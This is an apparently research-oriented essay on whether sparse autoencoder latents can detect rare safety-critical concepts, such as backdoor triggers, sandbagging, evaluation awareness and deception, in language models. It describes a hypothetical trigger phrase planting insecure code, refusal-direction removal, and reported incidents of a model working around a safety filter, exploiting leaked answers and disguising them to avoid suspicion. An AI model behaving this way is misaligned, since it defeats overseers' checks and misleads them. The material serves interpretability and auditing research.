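A missing latent is one possible reason, and Smith and colleagues suggest three others: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the latents for its components may be unreliable, or the dictionary may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real signal. They suspect a mixture. They also mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than latent probes did.

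Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports the opposite result. Goodfire and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, they trained their probes on artificial messages and tested them on real ones. Probes on latents from Llama 3.1 8B generalized better to the real messages than probes on the activations, even activation probes that could draw on the surrounding text.

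Goodfire offers several reasons for the difference. The step from artificial to real messages may have been larger than the changes in the earlier studies. The dictionary was also small, with eight latents per entry of the activation instead of the more usual 32, and many of the messages were in Japanese. On English text alone, the latent probes had no advantage. A small language model trained for the task also matched them on one measure and beat them on another. The report describes a company's own commercial project, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The results suggest that latents can make good detectors for concepts they cover, but names and addresses are far too common to provide much evidence about rare concepts.

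### Who misses the concept

A missing latent matters little when training a classifier to detect a concept, as long as labelled examples exist. Even a probe that uses only the latents can combine broader ones, as with New York City, although it may then fail on unfamiliar text. This approach is impossible only if nobody has examples of the concept.

In a causal analysis, researchers remove parts of an activation to see which ones affect the model's output, and they can treat the error as one of those parts. Suppose the output depends only on the third entry of the activation (3, 2, 1). Removing either city latent doesn't change the output, but removing the error does. The researchers learn that the output depends on something the latents don't capture, but not what it is.

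Ordinary behaviour can depend on SAE errors, so an influential error isn't by itself a sign of danger. The post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examines how Gemma-2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject when a relative clause separates them. Removing the errors destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of latents in later layers fully repaired it. The information in the errors therefore seems to have been captured by latents in those later layers. The post suggests that the errors may contain features that the model builds up over several layers. Comparing layers could help to identify a concept that one dictionary misses, but this evidence comes from a single grammatical task.

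Massive activations also complicate causal analysis. Researchers often start with the latents whose removal most harms the model's predictions. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that on average 47 of the top 50 such latents had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Many of the top latents together reconstruct the dominant direction, and removing one upsets the balance between the others. A list of the most influential latents can therefore consist largely of latents specific to one training run.

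A person reading the latents may see a missed concept as a mixture of broader ones, as a neighbouring concept, or not at all. They can't tell from the latents whether the text contains the concept. The fourth premise is therefore most accurate for enumerative safety, which depends on reading the dictionary and can't assume that anyone has examples of the danger.

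## Features that fire only on inputs missing from the training data

Adding latents and training on more text can give a dictionary a latent for a rare concept, but neither helps if the training text never contains that concept. The dictionary may still respond to a missing concept if the model represents it with directions it also uses for familiar ones. Models often seem to do this, which would explain why dictionaries trained on ordinary text work fairly well on chats and even on images. It is much less clear whether these dictionaries would work on a model's own hidden behaviour.

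### Rare and absent

If a concept occurs at random on a share $p$ of the tokens in a text source, the chance that $T$ training tokens from that source never include it is about $e^{-pT}$. A concept that occurs once in 100 billion tokens has a 92% chance of being absent from a training run of 8 billion tokens. In a run of a trillion tokens, it would appear about ten times on average, and the chance of missing it would be below 0.01%. Training on more text from the same source therefore makes it unlikely that a concept is missing by chance.

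If the source never contains the concept, $p$ is zero. A latent for the concept would not reduce the training loss, so the loss does not favor learning one, regardless of dictionary size or training length.

A sparse dictionary can represent a new input if its latents already cover the concepts in that input. Probably no dataset has a story about a nun repairing a submarine in a cathedral, but latents for nuns, repairs, submarines and cathedrals could represent it well. Missing training data leaves a gap in the dictionary only when an input produces a direction in the model's activations that no training text produced.

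### A hidden phrase

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to write insecure code whenever the prompt contains "the copper heron sleeps at noon" and to behave normally otherwise. The phrase does not appear in the text used to train the dictionary or to interpret its latents.

If a model has been fine-tuned to behave differently when it sees a particular phrase, neither the dictionary's latents nor its reconstruction error will show anything unusual until someone enters that phrase. Retraining the dictionary on the fine-tuned model wouldn't help if the training text still lacked the phrase, because the text would never trigger the behaviour.

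If someone enters the phrase, latents for copper, birds and sleep should fire. The other effects depend on how the fine-tuned model connects the phrase to the behaviour. The phrase might activate the direction that the model already uses for security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for such flaws in Claude 3 Sonnet. If a similar latent fired on a sentence about a bird, an auditor might well notice.

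Fine-tuning might instead create a new direction $t$ that marks the phrase. Suppose every activation in the dictionary's training data is orthogonal to $t$. Each training step changes a latent's encoder vector $e_i$ by a weighted sum of the activations on which the latent fired, so the component of $e_i$ along $t$ keeps its random starting value. This is only roughly true in practice, because common optimisers rescale each entry of the step. The decoder directions lose their components along $t$, because any output along $t$ increases the reconstruction error.

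When the phrase then adds $t$ with strength $s$ to an activation, the input to latent $i$ changes by

$$s\,(e_i \cdot t)$$

A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.016 along any given direction. Even with $s = 10$, the input to a latent would change by only about 0.16. That might activate a few latents that were already close to firing, but they would be unrelated to the phrase. The decoder can't reconstruct $t$, so nearly all of it ends up in the reconstruction error.

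| Input and mechanism | Latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Normal | Normal |
| The phrase, linked to an existing direction | One for insecure code fires unexpectedly | About normal |
| The phrase, linked to a new direction | Those for the words fire, perhaps with a few unrelated ones | Contains the new direction |

Real activations probably vary at least a little in every dimension, so a new direction would overlap with some familiar features. The dictionary would then reconstruct part of the new direction using the latents for those features, and a phrase that activates it might look like an odd mixture of known concepts.

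To act on the phrase by writing insecure code, the model probably also needs some of the features it already used for code, and latents for those features could fire in later layers or on later tokens. If the auditor examined an earlier layer or token, or if the behaviour itself also relied on new directions, the change would appear only in the reconstruction error.

Researchers already use dictionaries in much the same way to study fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes a small Gemma 3 model separately on four tasks and examines the changes with dictionaries trained on the original model. Because the dictionaries stay fixed, any change in the latents for the same text must come from the language model. However, the model may also change in ways that leave the latents the same and appear only in the dictionaries' reconstruction error.

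### Dictionaries moved to fine-tuned models

Whether a planted behaviour would be visible depends partly on how often fine-tuning reuses existing directions. The usual test compares a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a chat model, which is the base model trained further to answer users. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, 2024) trained one dictionary on each version of Mistral-7B, an open model, and then applied each dictionary to the other version.

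The chat model's prediction loss was 1.70 with its own activations, 1.78 with reconstructions from the chat dictionary, and 1.80 with reconstructions from the base dictionary, so switching dictionaries made little difference to the loss. Explained variance changed more, falling from 69% with the chat dictionary to 61% with the base dictionary. The chat dictionary explained 53% of the variance in the base model's activations, compared with 68% for the base model's own dictionary.

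These results exclude the fewer than 1% of activations with unusually large values, which dictionaries from the other model reconstructed poorly. These activations occur mostly at the first token of a text or at line breaks. Transfer also failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights unusually much. Training the Mistral base dictionary on another 5 million tokens fixed the problem with large values and made it about as good at reconstruction as a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million.

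Most of these tests used the Pile, the general text used to train the dictionaries, so they changed the model but not the kind of text. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) measured the two changes separately in six models. Moving from general text to chats increased unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the fine-tuned chat model added another 2–3%. The Qwen models showed little change at either step, perhaps because their base versions had already trained on many conversations.

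Galichin and colleagues also looked at tokens where the base and chat models' activations clearly differed (cosine similarity below 0.9). The base dictionary's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so it captured some of what was specific to the chat model. The latents active for the two models overlapped by only 10–50%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. If they are right, the copper heron phrase would probably activate at least some existing latents.

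He et al. found similarly good transfer to a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 real conversations, except in the last layer. But all these results are averages over general text or ordinary conversations. Kissane et al. used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens for most of their comparisons. A hidden phrase would almost certainly not appear in that sample, and even if it did, a large error on its six or seven tokens would hardly change the average.

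A crosscoder looks for new directions more directly, by learning one shared dictionary for the base and fine-tuned models. Earlier work with crosscoders reported concepts with no direction in the base model, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) warns that the way crosscoders enforce sparsity can distort such comparisons. A crosscoder also needs text on which the new behaviour occurs, so it has the same difficulty with a phrase missing from its training data.

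### The refusal direction

A sparse dictionary can reconstruct activations well on average and still represent one important behaviour poorly. Earlier research found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. This direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, taken at the last token before the answer. Removing it from the activations makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

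In a second post from 2024, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues tested how well dictionaries represent this direction in a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They trained two dictionaries, one on the Pile and one on a million real conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, and all other settings were identical.

The chat-trained dictionary explained 81% of the variance on chats, and the Pile-trained one explained 75%. The difference was much larger for refusal. One latent from the chat dictionary approximated the refusal direction at least as well as 32 latents from the Pile dictionary. That latent fired mostly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest latent in the Pile dictionary seemed to represent harm in general, and often fired on words such as "bomb". On 100 harmful requests, removing the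 chat latent's direction from the model suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself, while removing the Pile latent's direction worked less well.

The training text again mattered more than which model the activations came from. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chats represented the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's own activations on the Pile. Even a dictionary trained only on users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, did better than the Pile dictionary. A dictionary can therefore learn most of what it needs to represent refusal without training on any of the chat model's refusals, if its text includes enough requests that lead to refusal.

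Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions were too rare in the Pile for any of the dictionary's roughly 32,000 latents to represent them. If so, refusal is an example of a rare feature, and a larger dictionary trained on the Pile might also find it. The experiment used one small model and one dictionary per dataset, so chance may explain some of the difference between the dictionaries.

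Galichin and colleagues applied a dictionary trained on the base Gemma-2-2B model and general text to the chat model. The 64 latents that most strongly distinguished harmful from harmless requests could be combined into a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the refusal direction, which leaves out about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length. Removing this partial direction still cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the full refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. Latents can therefore capture enough of a learned behaviour to control it even when they miss much of its direction.

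A dictionary can match this one direction well without covering refusal completely. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different kinds of refusal and non-compliance have different directions, although steering a model along any of them has a similar effect.

### Longer texts and other unfamiliar inputs

Inputs can also be longer than anything in a dictionary's training data. He et al. trained dictionaries on passages of up to 1,024 tokens and tested two of them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and about 55 latents were active per token instead of 50. The error had stopped growing by then. The loss is modest, but some features may appear only in long texts, such as one for a contradiction between two distant passages. A dictionary could miss every such feature with little effect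 on the average error.

A latent that works well on familiar examples may also respond to only some unfamiliar ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that combinations of latents could detect a concept absent from their training data, but might cover only part of it. If a latent for dogs doesn't fire on unfamiliar photographs without dogs, that doesn't prove it works well, because it may rarely fire on anything unfamiliar, including new photographs of dogs.

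Results differ on whether latents work better than the original activations on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar kinds of text, probes on latents often did worse than probes on the original activations. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers using latents generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of images than those using the original embeddings, except with ResNet, an older type of network. The advantage may be specific to vision models.

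Sometimes a latent that generalises exists but is hard to find. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked in Gemma 2 for latents that show whether a question is answerable. Some worked well across several datasets, but the standard way of choosing latents from examples did not find them. An auditor with examples of only one form of a behaviour could likewise choose a latent that fits those examples and overlook one that generalises better.

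Dictionaries might also help to flag unfamiliar inputs. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), indicators calculated from sparse autoencoders detected small shifts in individual prompts, including some that lowered a model's performance on standard tests. Such an indicator might mark the copper heron phrase as unusual without showing what it does, and it would also mark many harmless prompts as unusual.

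### Images, conversations and abstract discussion

The best evidence that dictionaries can handle unfamiliar inputs comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained its dictionaries only on text, without any conversations in Claude's chat format. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge still fired on photographs of the bridge. A latent for security flaws in code fired on images of people bypassing security measures, and one for software backdoors fired on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

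Claude had been trained on images as well as text, which probably explains these results. If it represents a photograph of the bridge with the same direction as a written description, a latent trained on descriptions will fire on both, even though the photograph is new to the dictionary. This suggests that dictionaries generalise when the model has already connected the new input to something familiar.

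The image results are examples and don't measure coverage. Templeton and colleagues had to filter out latents that fired strongly on many images regardless of content. They also started from concepts known from text, so their examples can't show how many features occur only in images and have no latent.

Several latents also fired on a wide range of prompts in Claude's chat format, including one for dialogue and assistants. When the researchers set that latent to a strongly negative value, Claude stopped describing itself as an AI and called itself a person. However, the dictionary's training text did contain dialogue in other formats, including interviews, scripts and exchanges with older chatbots.

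Many latents also responded to both general discussion of a concept and specific cases of it. The latent for security flaws, for example, fired on articles about such flaws and on code that contained them. Anthropic hoped that if the training text included abstract discussion of deception or sabotage, the dictionary might have latents that also fire when a model actually deceives or sabotages, even if the text contained no example of a model doing so. Interpretability could then serve as a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that behaved well in training will also behave well in use. Templeton and colleagues call the observations very preliminary and warn against inferring too much from them.

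### What the hope requires

This would work on a model's own unusual behaviour only if the model represented doing something in much the same way as reading about it. Code is a favourable case because the model reads and writes the same kind of text. Deceiving a user may be different, since a model could have one direction for characters who lie and another, unrelated direction for false answers it has been trained to give.

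When Templeton and colleagues steered Claude by strongly activating a latent for secrecy, its written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. A direction learned from text about secrecy can therefore cause secretive behaviour, but Claude might not use this direction if it became secretive for some other reason, such as fine-tuning.

The latent must also distinguish doing something from thinking about it. When Claude was asked questions such as "How do you feel?", latents for ghosts, being trapped and AI that threatens humanity activated. Templeton and colleagues note that this doesn't imply malicious goals, since the model might use such latents to explain that it is harmless. But a latent for AI takeover that fires during an innocent conversation would be a poor way to detect a real attempt.

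*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) partly tests this with models that researchers had trained to underperform deliberately. One model had a latent for an assistant admitting that its information might be wrong, and this latent was more active on evaluations than on ordinary chats. The difference was smaller in the original model, and in the same model after a password had restored its full performance. The researchers considered such latents weak evidence of deliberate errors, and disagreed about whether the latents would have helped auditors who didn't know which models were underperforming.

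As hoped, a latent for a familiar idea responded to a planted behaviour. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and the behaviour appeared on ordinary evaluations without the password. By contrast, an auditor without the copper heron phrase would never see the insecure code. A closer test would be to find which features are active in a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears. Templeton and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2024.

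A sparse dictionary can learn a latent for insecure code from abstract discussion in its training text, but that discussion doesn't supply the trigger phrase. Even if the latent would fire on the phrase, an auditor would see it fire only if someone entered the phrase while the latent was being monitored. An auditor who can't guess the phrase would have to monitor the latent while the model is in use and wait for someone who knows the phrase to enter it.

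## Whether safety-critical concepts are rare

The third premise is that some safety-critical concepts are too rare to get their own latents. This is probably false for broad ideas such as deception, which are common in novels and newspapers. It is more plausible for detailed hazardous knowledge and for events inside a model that people seldom write about. No one appears to have counted how often such concepts occur, so most of the evidence comes from latents that researchers have found and described.

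### Four kinds of concept

Safety researchers worry about at least four kinds of concept, which differ in how often they occur. The entries below are rough expectations, not measurements.

| Kind | Example | In the model's original training text | In the dictionary's training data | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ideas | Deception | Common | Common | Common, mostly in harmless requests |
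| Hazardous knowledge | Making a pathogen spread more easily | Outlines common, details rare | The same, unless researchers add more | Rare |
| The model's own situation | Being tested | Rare, except in writing about AI | Depends on whether it includes chats and tests | Common in tests, rare elsewhere |
| Habits from fine-tuning | Cheating on coding tasks | Ingredients common, the habit itself absent | Absent from general text | Anywhere from never to every answer |

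A concept's frequency in the language model's training text influences whether the model forms a feature for it. Its frequency in the dictionary's training data influences whether that feature gets a latent, and its frequency when the model is in use determines how many chances an auditor has to see the latent fire.

Any concept becomes rare if the description is narrow enough. Deception is common in text, but a model deceiving its developers about a particular spreadsheet may never have appeared in any text. If every such description counted as a concept, the third premise would be trivially true. A narrow concept matters to an auditor only if, when it occurs, the broader latents do not activate or activate in a way that would not concern the auditor.

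### Deception, secrecy and betrayal

Templeton and colleagues described safety-related latents from two of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Dictionary | Examples of latents |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Secrecy, internal conflict, openness and honesty, sycophantic praise, security flaws in code |
| 34 million | Treacherous turns, biding one's time, manipulation, self-improving AI, scam emails, biological weapons |

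The table lists examples found mostly by giving the model a few well-chosen prompts, not by searching all the dictionaries for each concept. It therefore doesn't show that treacherous turns are rarer than secrecy or that only a very large dictionary can capture them. The smaller dictionaries may have a latent for treacherous turns that nobody looked for, or a broader one for betrayal.

The largest dictionary would supply most of the examples even if rarity had no effect. It has about 11 times as many alive latents as the smallest, so a latent drawn at random from the two combined would come from the largest 92% of the time. Many of its latents represent common things, such as the eleven for San Francisco.

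The text on which these latents fire most strongly also looks ordinary. For treacherous turns, Templeton and colleagues show passages about a company that changes its terms after a takeover, a website that adds advertisements after it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise. The latent for biding one's time fires on characters who wait years for revenge. Safety researchers worry that an AI system might behave in these ways, but people have always done so and written about it.

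A rough calculation suggests that such ideas could be well above the threshold. Suppose a typical novel of 130,000 tokens contains just one scene of deception, and the relevant feature is active on ten of the scene's tokens. The feature would then be active on one token in 13,000, about 80 times the threshold frequency for the smallest Claude dictionary and 900 times that for the largest. Even if only one book in 50 had such a scene, deception would still be slightly above the smallest dictionary's threshold.

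Templeton and colleagues were not surprised to find these latents, because the model's training text must have included many stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots. This makes it hard to accept Weng and colleagues' description of safety as "a low-frequency concept domain" for the most general safety concepts.

However, these passages don't show how often the latents fire, because Templeton and colleagues chose them from the 20 inputs that activate each latent most. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand could have the same top 20 inputs as one that fires on one in a million.

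### Hazardous knowledge

Biological weapons are a common subject in news, history and fiction. The latent that Templeton and colleagues found responds to general statements about them, for example that biological agents are hard to detect or that someone could alter a microbe to make it more harmful. An auditor could use a latent like this to notice that a conversation concerns biological weapons, but the latent wouldn't show whether the model has learned a particular laboratory step that most people don't know.

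Knowledge at that level of detail is more likely to fall below the threshold. A technique described in 20 specialist papers might take up 2,000 tokens of a trillion-token training set, or one token in 500 million. That is about 40 times rarer than the threshold for the largest Claude dictionary, and Anthropic researchers found that this dictionary had few latents on biological weapons. A developer may also remove dangerous documents from the training text, which lowers the frequency further. Removing them might also keep the model from learning the technique, so there would be no feature for the dictionary to miss.

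A model may have no separate feature for a dangerous step such as making a virus airborne. It could represent the step by combining features for a virus, a mutation and an airborne particle, all of which also appear in vaccine research. A dictionary could then have a latent for each of these features and still give an auditor little warning. A larger dictionary might not help, because the difficulty would be in recognising the dangerous combination rather than in covering rare features.

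How much the missing detail matters depends on the auditor's purpose. A broad latent may be enough to block conversations about biological weapons. But an auditor who wants to find out whether a model knows more than a biology textbook contains needs to distinguish between levels of detail, and the rarest details matter most.

### Being tested

Before chatbots became common, almost nobody wrote text from the viewpoint of an AI system undergoing a safety test. If models represented this situation with a dedicated feature, a dictionary trained on ordinary text would probably miss it. The evidence so far suggests that models represent it at least partly through more familiar ideas.

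Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself and recorded which latents fired. They filtered out latents that also fired on a question about the weather, to isolate what was distinctive about the personal questions. The remaining latents included ones for ghosts, threatening AI, robots, people who insincerely say they are fine, and fictional characters who realise they are in a story. All of these came from the smallest dictionary, and none stands for Claude itself. The model seems to describe its situation partly with ideas from stories about machines and people.

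Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, released with the model in 2025, contains a more systematic analysis. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of an intermediate version of the model. Some latents have index numbers above one million, so the dictionary probably had at least a million latents. The researchers then compared the final model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They looked for the latents whose average activity had increased most on tests designed to elicit bad behaviour.

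The four latents that stood out respond to fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety and the Rationalist movement, an online community with a strong interest in AI risk. Together they indicate a scenario that looks artificial and resembles something an AI safety researcher would write, although none is specifically about being tested. As in the New York City example, several broad latents jointly identify a narrower concept.

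The researchers then suppressed these latents and other directions related to tests or unreality, one at a time, on 100 of the tempting scenarios. Without intervention, the model never misbehaved and said it was being tested in over 80% of the scenarios. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour to at most 8–9%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen latents produced no misbehaviour. The broad latents therefore carry at least some of the information that affects how the model acts when it suspects a test.

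The four latents don't appear to carry all the information about testing. In an earlier version of the model, their activity only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned among those that didn't mention a test. A more specific feature that has no latent could explain this, but so could chance differences between responses or influences unrelated to testing.

The concept of being tested can be much more common in one set of transcripts than in another. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe a single activation in words, to find signs that Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so. Signs of recognition, spoken or unspoken, appeared in 7.6% of its turns in automated safety tests, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) from Anthropic employees' own coding sessions.

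Even 0.3% of turns is not especially rare for a dictionary feature. If each turn had 500 tokens and the feature fired once in each of the seven turns, it would fire on about one token in 190,000, five times the threshold frequency for the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. A dictionary could therefore learn the feature from such sessions, but older web text alone might contain no examples of it. Seven turns are too few for a precise rate, and some may be errors because the verbalizer sometimes produces made-up details.

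### Habits acquired in fine-tuning

OpenAI used existing latents to find a habit that a model had acquired in fine-tuning. It was studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model malicious in general. For example, after training on insecure code or harmful car-repair advice, GPT-4o may suggest robbing a bank to a user who needs money.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment with a TopK dictionary of 2.1 million latents, 64 of which could be active on each token. They trained it on the base version of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of text similar to the model's original training data.

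1. They measured each latent's average value on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most.
2. They steered the original model by adding each latent's direction to its activations, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40 so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and selected the ten with the strongest effect.

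The strongest latent was one for a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on prompts that ask the model to play a character without ethics. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

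The dictionary had learned these latents from general text, without any data from the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers. If this is right, an apparently new habit needs no new feature, and the relevant frequency is how often villains and sarcasm appear in ordinary writing. If the one-over-$N$ rule holds for this dictionary and most of its latents are alive, its threshold is about one in 2.1 million tokens, or once in 16 novels, and villains and sarcasm are surely more common than that.

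The ranking doesn't show how often the latents fire, because it uses average values, and a latent's average can rise because it fires more often or more strongly. Counting words wouldn't show this either, because most of the ten respond to the character of a long passage rather than to particular words.

The toxic-persona latent also gave early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data, the latent's activity rose noticeably once 5% of the examples were bad. Misalignment appeared in the behavioural test only once 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

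Wang and colleagues knew what they were looking for, however, and the behaviour was obvious and easy to reproduce. Fine-tuning was brief, so the change stood out. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts that reveal the misbehaviour, the toxic-persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An auditor could have found them by reading 100 descriptions, but would also have had to recognise sarcasm as a sign of danger. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour of any fine-tuned model, so the misbehaviour seems to be a mixture of latents, with no latent of its own.

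Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a harder test earlier in 2025, in which the auditors didn't know what behaviour to look for. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that score an AI system's answers during training. Three of four teams worked out this hidden objective, and the successful teams had sparse autoencoders among their tools. But the researchers had planted the objective partly by training the model on many documents about these errors, so the idea was common in the fine-tuning data. The audit therefore provides little evidence about whether such teams could find an objective that a model picks up from a few scattered examples.

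In Claude Mythos Preview, cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions became more common during post-training. Anthropic had difficulty attributing these changes to particular internal representations, partly because the effect of a given latent often changed during training. Searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands sometimes worked better. Both behaviors were common enough for researchers to measure, so rarity is not the only reason a behavior may lack a clear latent.

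A habit could even be too common to get a latent. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same direction with the same strength to every activation. A dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model can reproduce it with the decoder's constant offset $b$, without any latent firing. An aim that was always present could therefore be missing from the list of latents. Comparing the model with an earlier version would reveal the shift, which is one advantage of the method OpenAI and Anthropic used.

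### The idea of lying and the act of lying

A latent for the concept of lying fires on text about lies, whereas a marker of the model's own lying would fire when the model asserts something it represents as false. Either the latent or the marker can fire without the other.

| Situation | Text about lying | Model lying |
|---|---|---|
| The model summarises a fraud trial | Yes | No |
| The model reports that all tests passed after seeing one fail | No | Yes |
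| The model plans in writing to hide a failed test, then hides it | Yes | Yes |

A dictionary trained on novels can capture the model's own lying only if the model uses the same direction to represent the idea of lying and the act of lying. If it does, the dictionary can capture the act even when the act is extremely rare.

In an early example, a user told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which is impossible because the word was still in its input. Templeton and colleagues examined the latents active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Setting it to twice its maximum value made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Activating a latent for openness and honesty also produced an honest answer. This is weak evidence that a model's representation of lying is active when it lies, because the latent they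 noticed was not one for deception and Claude may only have been playing along.

Anthropic has since examined more realistic cases. It used sparse autoencoder latents, among other tools, to assess Claude Opus 4.6, and monitored them on a large scale while training Claude Mythos Preview. For Mythos, researchers first listed concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, then found matching latents by comparing pairs of texts with and without each concept. They flagged a training transcript when a latent's highest value was in the top 1% of a reference set, then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

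That last step was necessary because the latents respond to the idea of a behavior as well as the behavior itself. If a model covered up a mistake in one transcript in 100,000, flagging the top 1% of a million transcripts would yield 10,000 transcripts, of which at most about ten would contain cover-ups.

Some of the remaining cases suggest that the latents do respond to the act. In one coding session, a safety filter stopped Mythos from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then left a way for the user to add the setting later. Latents for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote an explanatory comment, although the comment mentioned neither. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate, so the latents may have tracked getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so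 was wrong.

In another session, Mythos accidentally retrieved the answer to its task from records it was not supposed to read. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer. After the answer appeared, latents for cheating and privileged information fired strongly. Later, Mythos submitted the answer with an artificially wide margin of error to avoid looking suspicious, and latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation fired. This contrast is more informative than the latents' activity alone because it shows that they weren't active throughout the session. But Mythos also discussed how to avoid suspicion in its written reasoning, so the latents may have been responding to that text.

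Activating these latents can also have unexpected effects. In a session where Mythos was searching for passwords and access keys it didn't have, strongly activating a latent for unsafe code made the model refuse to continue. Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both an action and the disapproval attached to it. A latent for a forbidden act may therefore be active because the model is about to commit the act or because the model is about to refuse.

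### The latents that nobody reports

Almost all of this evidence comes from latents that researchers found, so it can't show how many concepts have no latent. Suppose there are 100 safety-critical concepts, and a dictionary has a 95% chance of covering each of the 50 common ones and a 2% chance of covering each of the 50 rare ones. It would cover about 48 common concepts and one rare one. Almost all the latents found would therefore represent common concepts, even though half the concepts are rare.

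The search methods add to this effect. Ranking latents by how much they changed always produces a top ten, even if no latent represents the most important change. Flagging transcripts in which a deception latent fires misses deception that activates no such latent. The Sonnet 4.5 analysis found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed during training. Anthropic treated this as some evidence that the model wasn't strategically deceptive, but noted that the experiments were far from airtight. The analysis would also have found none if the model were deceptive but the dictionary had no latent for its deception.

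The choice of examples can also make rare concepts look more common among safety problems than they are. A researcher who wants to show that dictionaries are incomplete will naturally choose concepts that dictionaries miss. In one well-known failure, a dictionary trained on general text captured refusal poorly in a small Qwen model, but researchers did not choose refusal at random from a list of safety concepts.

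### A measurement that would settle the premise

The premise is only that some safety-critical concepts are below the threshold, so one verified example would establish it for a given dictionary. The example must be a concept that the model represents, that is rare in the dictionary's training data, and that no latent or small group of latents detects. Showing that the dictionary captures many other safety-critical concepts could not disprove the premise, because it might still miss an untested one, but a broad enough set of tests could show that the problem is uncommon.

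Researchers would need to choose the list of safety concepts before looking at any dictionary. The list should include all four kinds, from broad concepts such as deception to the narrowest ones that would change an auditor's decision. Each concept should be paired with a harmless one of similar frequency, such as a hazardous technique with an equally obscure technique in cheese-making. If dictionaries lack latents for both groups equally often at each frequency, only rarity matters. If they lack latents for the safety concepts more often, something besides rarity must also be contributing.

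Counting occurrences would be the most laborious step. Finding 100 examples of a concept at the largest Claude dictionary's threshold would take more than 9 million short passages, as it would when measuring sensitivity. A fast filter could pass only the most promising 0.1%, or about 9,400, to careful raters. Rating a random sample of the rejected passages wouldn't reveal how many examples the filter had missed, because even if 10,000 contained none, the remaining millions could still contain up to about 2,800 at the 95% confidence level. It would be better to hide 100 known examples in the text and see how many the filter passes on. If it passes on 80, researchers can multiply their count by 1.25, provided that the hidden examples resemble the natural ones.

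Researchers would have to repeat the count in the model's original training text, the dictionary's data and records of real use. To check that the model represents each concept, they could train a probe on labelled activations and test it on unfamiliar examples. Then they could use dictionaries of several sizes to plot the share of concepts with a latent against $Nf$, as in the threshold experiment. They could also measure how often each latent fires when its concept is present.

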